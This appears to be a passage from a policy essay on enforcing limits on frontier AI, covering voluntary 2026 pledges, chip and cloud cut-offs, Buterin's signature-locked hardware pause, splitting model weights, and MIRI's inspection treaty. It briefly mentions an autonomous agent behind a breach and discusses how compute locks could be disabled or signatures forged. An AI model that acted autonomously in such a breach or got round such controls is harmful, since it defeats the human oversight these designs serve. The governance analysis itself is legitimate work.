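Victims can also sue. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, under California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the agent acted autonomously. Decentralists have reason to like lawsuits because injured people can sue without a regulator's permission. But a company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a catastrophe.

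### Three pacts without penalties

Six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to adopt internal controls, give staff enough power to stop models from hacking, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of each board review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* states that the accord is not legally enforceable, though its text allows for later laws.

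Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audits. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not name any. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry and mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable, describing the framework as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Boards that receive an outside auditor's report will at least find it harder to plead ignorance in court. But a board answers to shareholders, who may profit from a violation that endangers everyone else.

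Duball notes that Trump's list of agencies omitted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could give a public promise some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken promise may count as deception. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek heavy penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaching it, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. But the accord's wording is vague, and the FTC would have to choose to bring a case that the president had not encouraged.

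*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026, is addressed to governments as well as companies. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. It asks for mandatory testing of models before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The institution would also convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but the call doesn't say what they should do once they have met. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

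The Paris Call of 9 November comes closer to a limit on training. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promise to install mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, but they don't promise to use these mechanisms at any particular point. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate", which leaves a reluctant company considerable discretion.

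*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The declaration imposes no penalties, but its signatories promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognize, so enforcement depends on national laws. That could work in a country with a strong law, but the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or xAI.

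### An internet without an overseer

Some writers would rather strengthen many institutions than create the international one that Finland and Norway want to explore. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) takes the internet as a model because no single body runs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate internet addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names.

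Komaitis finds the history of internet security especially instructive. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. An emergency centre opened soon afterwards, but rather than it becoming a world cybersecurity authority, many countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams. A forum called FIRST opened in 1990 for them to share what they learned.

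For AI, he wants a network of national and regional institutes that test models by comparable methods and share incident reports. An institute in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that evaluators in Silicon Valley would miss. Accreditation would show which institutes could handle advanced models securely. He worries most that governments now rely on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He wants only to prevent any one participant from controlling this knowledge, not to give every participant an equal vote.

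A network like this would improve warnings and publicity. A developer would find it harder to influence twenty institutes than one, and a government that ignored its own institute might have to answer another country's findings. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet.

The main objection is that internet bodies mostly coordinate parties who already want to connect. A network that ignores the common standards cuts itself off, so it has a reason to follow them even if nobody monitors it. An AI developer that ignores a compute limit can still train its model, and it gains most when its rivals obey. Internet bodies have also been reluctant to punish anyone. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working.

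Companies can sometimes impose graduated sanctions without a state, as browser makers did on Symantec. Symantec was once among the largest sellers of the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own domains without permission, and required it to log every new certificate publicly. After more problems emerged in 2017, Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Symantec sold the business. The sanctions worked because a few browser makers had great power over Symantec, whose certificates were useless if the main browsers rejected them.

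In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) offers broader evidence for distributed governance. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that very different institutions had arrived at similar priorities. He argues that countries can cooperate if their rules achieve equivalent results, even when methods differ. This could help with penalties, since one country might fine a developer while another withdraws its permit. But the shared priorities he lists, such as data protection, health and helping workers adapt, don't require anyone to give up a decisive advantage, and Turbov himself describes "accountability through partnership rather than compliance through enforcement".

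### Cutting off computers

In AI, the closest equivalent to a browser maker is a company that controls the supply of compute. Cloud companies can act fastest. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before ending its hosting, and Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another host. A developer that rents 100,000 chips would have more trouble finding a replacement.

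There is no public record of a cloud company cutting off service to a leading AI developer over dangerous training. Cloud companies have little incentive to do so, because they count these developers among their largest customers and own stakes in some of them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, for example, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The threat of losing cloud service also wouldn't deter a company that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do.

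Refusing to sell chips is slower but reaches those companies too. It is probably the strongest penalty short of force, because a developer could pay a fine and carry on as before, but can't do that without new chips. In the compliance condition, it raises the value of future membership, because a developer that cheats risks losing access to new chips. If the leaders' training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a developer that started level with them but couldn't buy chips for two years would end up with runs about a twenty-fifth the size of theirs.

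The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, shows how severe the penalty can be. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It agreed to pay $892 million, with another $300 million suspended as long as it complied with the settlement. The next year the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main business.

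The ban lasted only three months. After speaking to President Xi, President Trump asked officials to help ZTE, saying that too many Chinese jobs were at risk. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors. The case shows the risk of relying on one government to enforce a penalty, since its president could bargain the penalty away.

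The case also shows why intermediate penalties matter. A government that must choose between a fine the offender will barely notice and a penalty that would destroy a major company may be unwilling to impose the heavier one. A shorter ban, or one covering only the newest chips, would be easier to impose and so a more credible threat.

Supply denial weakens with repeated use, because it gives other countries a reason to make their own chips. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Huawei's phone business collapsed, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and it now designs AI chips too. A ban on new purchases also doesn't disable the chips a developer already has. A developer with a site like Colossus 2 could still complete a dangerous run, so the ban might punish the run without preventing it.

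Cutting off a developer's supply of advanced chips conflicts with decentralist aims because so few countries can impose this penalty. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the key steps in making the chips. Any country that controls an essential step can cut off a buyer without the others' agreement, so this division of power is poorly suited to preventing abuse. The countries also have very unequal influence over one another. Washington has pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China, but it is hard to imagine the Dutch cutting off an American developer against Washington's wishes. The people most exposed to the penalty therefore have the least say in it, which fails the first test of a decentralist-compatible limit.

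### The missing layers

American nuclear power shows how several layers of punishment can work together. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. It keeps its ratings from the public, but chief executives learn them in front of one another, and poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance costs. A federal regulator can also shut a plant down.

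In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, had complained to the company's managers for years. After the shutdown, it wrote to the board, and the two top executives soon left. Industry pressure had apparently been too weak until the regulator acted, but it then helped to change the company's leadership.

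AI lacks an association of this sort. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It could become the lowest layer, where developers warn and penalize one another, if members gave it the power to fine or expel them and if expulsion deprived them of something they needed. Nvidia could make expulsion a serious threat by refusing to sell to expelled members, but the White House accord doesn't call for it to refuse anyone. Companies that jointly cut off a competitor also risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids some group boycotts. Ostrom's seventh principle would require governments to let developers punish one another, perhaps through a narrow exemption for safety rules.

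The next missing layer is a national authority that can stop a training run in progress. In the West Basin, a court could bind the city that refused to sign the pumpers' agreement. An American court could also order a developer to stop, but only if the run violated a law and someone had evidence of the violation before the run ended. The EU has a law and an enforcement office, but most of the largest data centres lie outside its territory.

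There is almost no authority above states that could punish a developer. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could carry a warning from one to the other. A few days later Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but either country can veto them. Each could still punish the other with tariffs or export bans. But without an agreed limit and a trusted finding that someone had broken it, the other side would probably treat this as ordinary rivalry and retaliate.

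Most of the graduated penalties don't apply to military projects. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security, and if a government fined its own laboratory, the money would stay within the government.

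## Designs that divide the power to stop AI compute

A government is unlikely to punish its own military for breaking an AI limit. Vitalik Buterin's solution is to build the limit into the chips, so that military computers would stop along with everyone else's. Under his hardware pause, the world's large AI computers could run only with the continuing consent of three international bodies. In November 2026 he also suggested dividing AI models between countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, proposes a more conventional design, a treaty with inspectors and escalating penalties.

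### How the hardware pause would work

Buterin outlined the pause in January 2025 as what he would favour if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would give people the ability to cut the compute available worldwide by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. The steps are:

1. Manufacturers add a small security chip to all new industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
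2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The security chip checks the signatures. If all three are valid, the hardware runs for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops until all three bodies sign again.

In effect, each body signs a statement such as "week 14" without naming a device, so a signature that keeps one machine running will keep them all running. The security chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so that nobody could privately give one to a favoured army.

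This all-or-nothing property is central to Buterin's case. A law that orders data centres to shut down can exempt the military, and he expects such exemptions to spread. He also thinks a hardware limit would survive changes in technology better than most rules, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of methods. Cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people could stop a runaway AI. Until a pause was needed, the ability to impose one would do developers little harm, and the nuisance of fetching a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

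Buterin says a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid vaccines took less than a year to develop instead of the usual several, which supports his general idea but not the hundred-to-one ratio. Alignment may also be harder to speed up than vaccine trials, because nobody knows what a finished solution would look like.

The target of 90–99% allows for the computers the scheme would leave alone, including those in people's homes and in small countries that refused to take part. If all of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips were as fast as an H100, 1% of them gathered in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month. The pause would therefore work much better if the remaining chips were scattered among many owners.

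### A pause button or a moratorium

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres. Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025) in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, and cited AI's effects on jobs and children's development. According to Basu (2025) in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, Buterin replied that it would be better to build a pause button now, which could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks became more acute. He also wanted policymakers to treat huge data centres differently from small or decentralized systems.

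A moratorium would take effect at once, but only on new data centers in one country. Colossus 2, which already exists, could still be used for training. A pause button would work at existing sites fitted with the new hardware, but someone would have to recognize when to press it and be willing to do so. Until then, the number of chips would keep growing, and so would the cost of switching them off.

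### Accidental and deliberate halts

Suppose each body fails to sign in 1% of weeks because of a technical fault, a strike or a budget dispute, and the failures are independent. All three sign in 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%, of weeks, and the chips stop by accident in the other 3%. The chance of at least one accidental halt in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>156</sup>, or about 79%. To reduce that chance to 1%, each body would have to miss only about one week in 300 years.

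The bodies could instead agree that any two signatures are enough. The table compares these rules with a third that requires only one signature. Its last column assumes that there is a real danger and that each body independently has a 50% chance of refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed to run | Accidental halt in a given week | At least one in a year | Refusals needed for a deliberate halt | Chance of a halt in a real danger |
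|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 3% | 79% | One | 87.5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 1.5% | Two | 50% |
| One of three | 0.0001% | 0.005% | Three | 12.5% |

Two-of-three nearly eliminates accidental halts, but it also makes a justified halt much less likely. Another remedy is to let the chips run for one extra week after a missed signature. Under three-of-three, an accidental halt would then require missed signatures two weeks in a row, which has about a 4% chance of happening each year. But a deliberate halt would also begin a week later, and Colossus 2 needs only a week or two to repeat Grok 4's training run. The extra week also wouldn't help much if a funding dispute kept one of the bodies from signing for a month.

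Three-of-three also conflicts with the first condition of a decentralist-compatible limit, that no single actor can impose, lift or abuse it. The chips need all three signatures to keep running, so any one signatory can stop them by refusing to sign. A signatory could use that power to extort concessions from developers. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, all of it dependent on these chips, would lose nearly $1 billion for each week of a halt. A signatory could also refuse for longer than the two years Buterin has in mind, since the signatures have no built-in end date.

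Under a two-of-three rule, no single body could stop or restart the chips. This rule fits decentralist principles better, but two captured or mistaken bodies could keep the chips running through an emergency. Buterin's choice of three-of-three makes sense if the greater fear is that nobody will stop the chips in time.

### Why it cannot punish one violator

Suppose ten developers have agreed to a limit and one of them exceeds it slightly. With an all-or-nothing signal, the signatories can only ignore the offence or stop all ten. If a week's halt costs each developer $1 billion, imposing that loss on the tenth developer also costs the nine that complied a total of $9 billion. The signatories will probably ignore the offence, and the tenth developer can predict this.

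The pause therefore has no graduated sanctions. It is closer to the grim trigger, which Ostrom had never known a group to use.

A shared penalty might encourage developers to watch each other, since one company's recklessness could shut them all down. But a developer that discovered a rival's violation would have a reason to keep quiet, because its report might trigger a halt that closed its own data centres. Ostrom's irrigators had no such reason to hide a theft, because the fine fell on the thief and the person who reported him kept his water.

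Signatures that named particular machines would solve this problem. The three bodies could stop one data centre for a day, then for a month. But they could also exempt an ally's army or shut down AI computing in a country they disliked, which is what Buterin wanted to prevent. He gives up the ability to punish individual offenders in return for equal treatment. This is reasonable for an emergency brake, but some other institution would have to deal with ordinary violations.

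A complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial limit, because inspectors would only need to check whether the chips were running, not what they were computing. They could easily notice a large data centre that still needed full cooling during a halt.

### Choosing the signatories

Buterin doesn't say which international bodies should sign or who would appoint their leaders. Three bodies provide little protection if one government controls two of them, just as the party bosses Vincent Ostrom described could control offices that looked independent. Governments can also pressure a body without appointing its leaders. The United States, long the largest funder of the World Health Organization, left it in January 2026.

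Three-of-three offers some protection against one body being slow to recognize a danger, but does not protect against a false alarm. If one body is slow, as the WHO was with airborne transmission of Covid, either of the other two can act without it.

People outside these bodies would have little say. Most international organizations answer to governments, many of which aren't accountable to voters. Someone who relied on an AI service at work would have no vote on a halt and perhaps only a few days' notice of it. The signatories could publish the evidence they would need before refusing to sign, which would make their decisions easier to predict and criticize.

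### Chips outside the scheme

The signature lock applies to new hardware, so chips already in use would keep running through a halt. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, every new chip had a lock and nobody scrapped an old one, locked chips would provide 90% of compute after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. If compute tripled every year, reaching these levels would take about two and four years. Either pace is uncomfortably slow for people who expect superintelligence within three years. Buyers who saw the scheme coming would also have a reason to stock up on unlocked chips first.

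Chipmakers that refused to join would pose a growing problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) gives a speculative estimate that about three factories make the main processing part of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors could check the locks there. But China is building its own chip industry, and any chipmaker outside the scheme could advertise that its chips would still work during a pause.

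Owners might also disable the locks, and an owner may be a state with skilled engineers and years of physical access to the hardware. Scher regards controls built into chips as the ideal way to monitor AI, but warns that current chips are not secure enough. Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch tampering. Those inspections would need to cover military sites too, or the military would in effect have the exemption he wants to avoid.

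### If someone can forge a signature

The pause would also depend on cryptography, and AI is finding weaknesses in it. Mowshowitz reports that in December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. An AI able to break older cryptography might be what the signatories wanted to stop.

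If one body refused to sign, anyone who could forge its signature could restart the chips. It would be safer for each body to sign with both an old method and a new one, and for the chips to require both signatures. Giving each body a different method would not help much, because the forger would need to break only the method of the body that refused. As long as the blockchain's own cryptography held, a forger would also have to publish the false signature there, and the body that had refused could denounce it.

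A manufacturer might fix the checking method permanently in the hardware, but then a single mathematical discovery could make every lock useless. If the locks accept updates, whoever approves the updates could remove the locks. The same three bodies would therefore have to approve each update, and the arrangement would be only as trustworthy as its update process.

### Splitting a model between countries

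Buterin's later idea would divide control over a particular AI model. *Contra Scott on SURA* discusses how Buterin would approach safety if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reports that he suggested a "transparent sandbox" (a closed environment in which software can run without affecting anything outside), with the model's weights physically split across jurisdictions. The split was meant to make it harder for one organization to control the complete set.

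One design would split a model's layers, in order, among three countries, with a third in each. Each site would do its part of the calculation and send the result to the next. No country could run the model alone, and any one of them could stop it by withdrawing its part.

The distances would slow the model down. If the three sites were 6,000 kilometres apart, a signal in an optical fibre would take about 0.03 seconds to travel between two sites, or 0.09 seconds to go round all three. The model must finish one token before it starts the next, so it could not write a single answer faster than about 11 tokens a second. An AI agent that wrote 100,000 tokens one after another would take at least two and a half hours because of this delay. But many users' requests could pass between the sites at once, so the model could still serve many people.

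Copies are a more serious problem, because a company that trains the whole model before dividing it has held the complete weights and could have kept a copy. To prevent this, the hosts would need to keep the model in pieces from the first step of training, as Pluralis did with its much smaller model. They would also have to guard against spies, who could assemble the whole model by stealing each piece once.

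Split weights would allow milder penalties than the hardware pause. A host worried about one model could limit the number of requests it processed for that model, or withhold its share of the weights for a day, while every other model continued to run. But the arrangement would bind only the people who used that model. A developer could train another model elsewhere, and a company that expected to win the AI race would have little reason to give foreign hosts a veto over its product. Splitting weights is therefore better at preventing one organization from monopolizing a powerful AI than at preventing anyone from building one.

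It would also have to coexist with Buterin's support for open models. EconoTimes describes his wider alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Control of a model can't be divided once anyone can download it, so somebody would have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish. A licensing body that made that decision could hold much of the power that decentralists distrust.

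### The MIRI treaty

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI would rely on inspectors and governments. In August 2025, Scher presented a draft treaty with 16 articles that would create an agency called the IAIA, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor AI chips and inspect suspicious sites. He compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and he thinks the world should brake early because nobody knows where the edge is.

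*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Covenant-72B's run would have fallen in this range, and Marin's would have been banned. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

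Unlike a hardware pause, the agreement would let people keep using existing AI. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

Like Plan A, it starts with the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add other powerful countries but would stay small to act quickly. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

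Scher describes a range of penalties, starting with more inspections of a suspected country, as Iran faced under its 2015 nuclear deal. Economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes could follow, as in the UN measures against North Korea. The last resort would be to destroy AI infrastructure. He cites two precedents for this: Stuxnet, a cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

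This is much closer to graduated sanctions than Buterin's pause, but both examples involve powerful states punishing weaker ones. Nobody has a comparable way to punish the United States or China. Either could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons, so the treaty would depend on each believing it was better off complying.

The treaty would also intrude on many people's work. Scher counts one or two thousand technical staff at the leading AI companies and perhaps 100,000 people in a wider group that includes hardware firms. Inspectors might interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in their offices. He admits that verifying the research ban is one of the plan's weak points, and that verification would become much harder once AI did most of the research. Another weak point is that a government that knew inspectors were coming in a year could first move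 some of its chips to a secret site.

MIRI's researchers list some authoritarian risk among the drawbacks of their agreement, though they think the present course carries more. If the council could act only when both founding members agreed, neither would be a central authority by itself, but the two together would look very much like one to a country outside the council.

### The three designs compared

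The next table scores the designs on the binding and decentralist-compatible tests and on Ostrom's eight principles. Many entries are debatable, especially for split weights, which is still only a brief suggestion.

| | Hardware pause | Split weights | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Partly: stops locked chips, including armies', but no others | No: developers can train other models | Partly: doubtful against the United States and China |
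| **Decentralist-compatible** | Partly: no spying on users, but one body can halt everything | Partly: no host can run the model alone, but any can stop it | No: two governments lead, and researchers face close scrutiny |
| 1. Clear boundaries | Partly: old chips fall outside | Yes, for one model | Yes, though small sites are hard to find |
| 2. Fit with conditions, fair sharing of costs | No: the same halt for everyone | Partly: hosts can treat models differently | Partly: stricter rules for larger runs |
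| 3. Users help change the rules | No | Host countries might | Mainly the council |
| 4. Monitoring | Partly: random inspections | Partly: hosts see their own part | Strong for chips, weak for research |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | No | Partly: hosts can slow or suspend a model | Yes |
| 6. Ways to settle disputes | None specified | None specified | Yes |
| 7. Freedom to organize | Yes, until a halt | Depends on host governments | Limited |
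| 8. Nested layers | No: one signal for all | Partly: several countries, but one layer | Yes: national and international |

None of the designs passes both tests. The treaty satisfies more of Ostrom's principles than the others, yet decentralists would probably like it least. One reason is that the principles describe managing a resource day after day, which requires inspectors, hearings and penalties. Buterin's pause avoids most of these, so it can't do much about a violation too small to justify stopping the world's AI.

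The treaty and the pause could partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Inspectors could handle ordinary violations, while a hardware lock could give governments a last resort less dangerous than bombing a data centre. But to replace bombing, the lock would have to stop one country's chips and leave everyone else's running. The signature holders would then have to name a target, so they would regain the power to grant exemptions.
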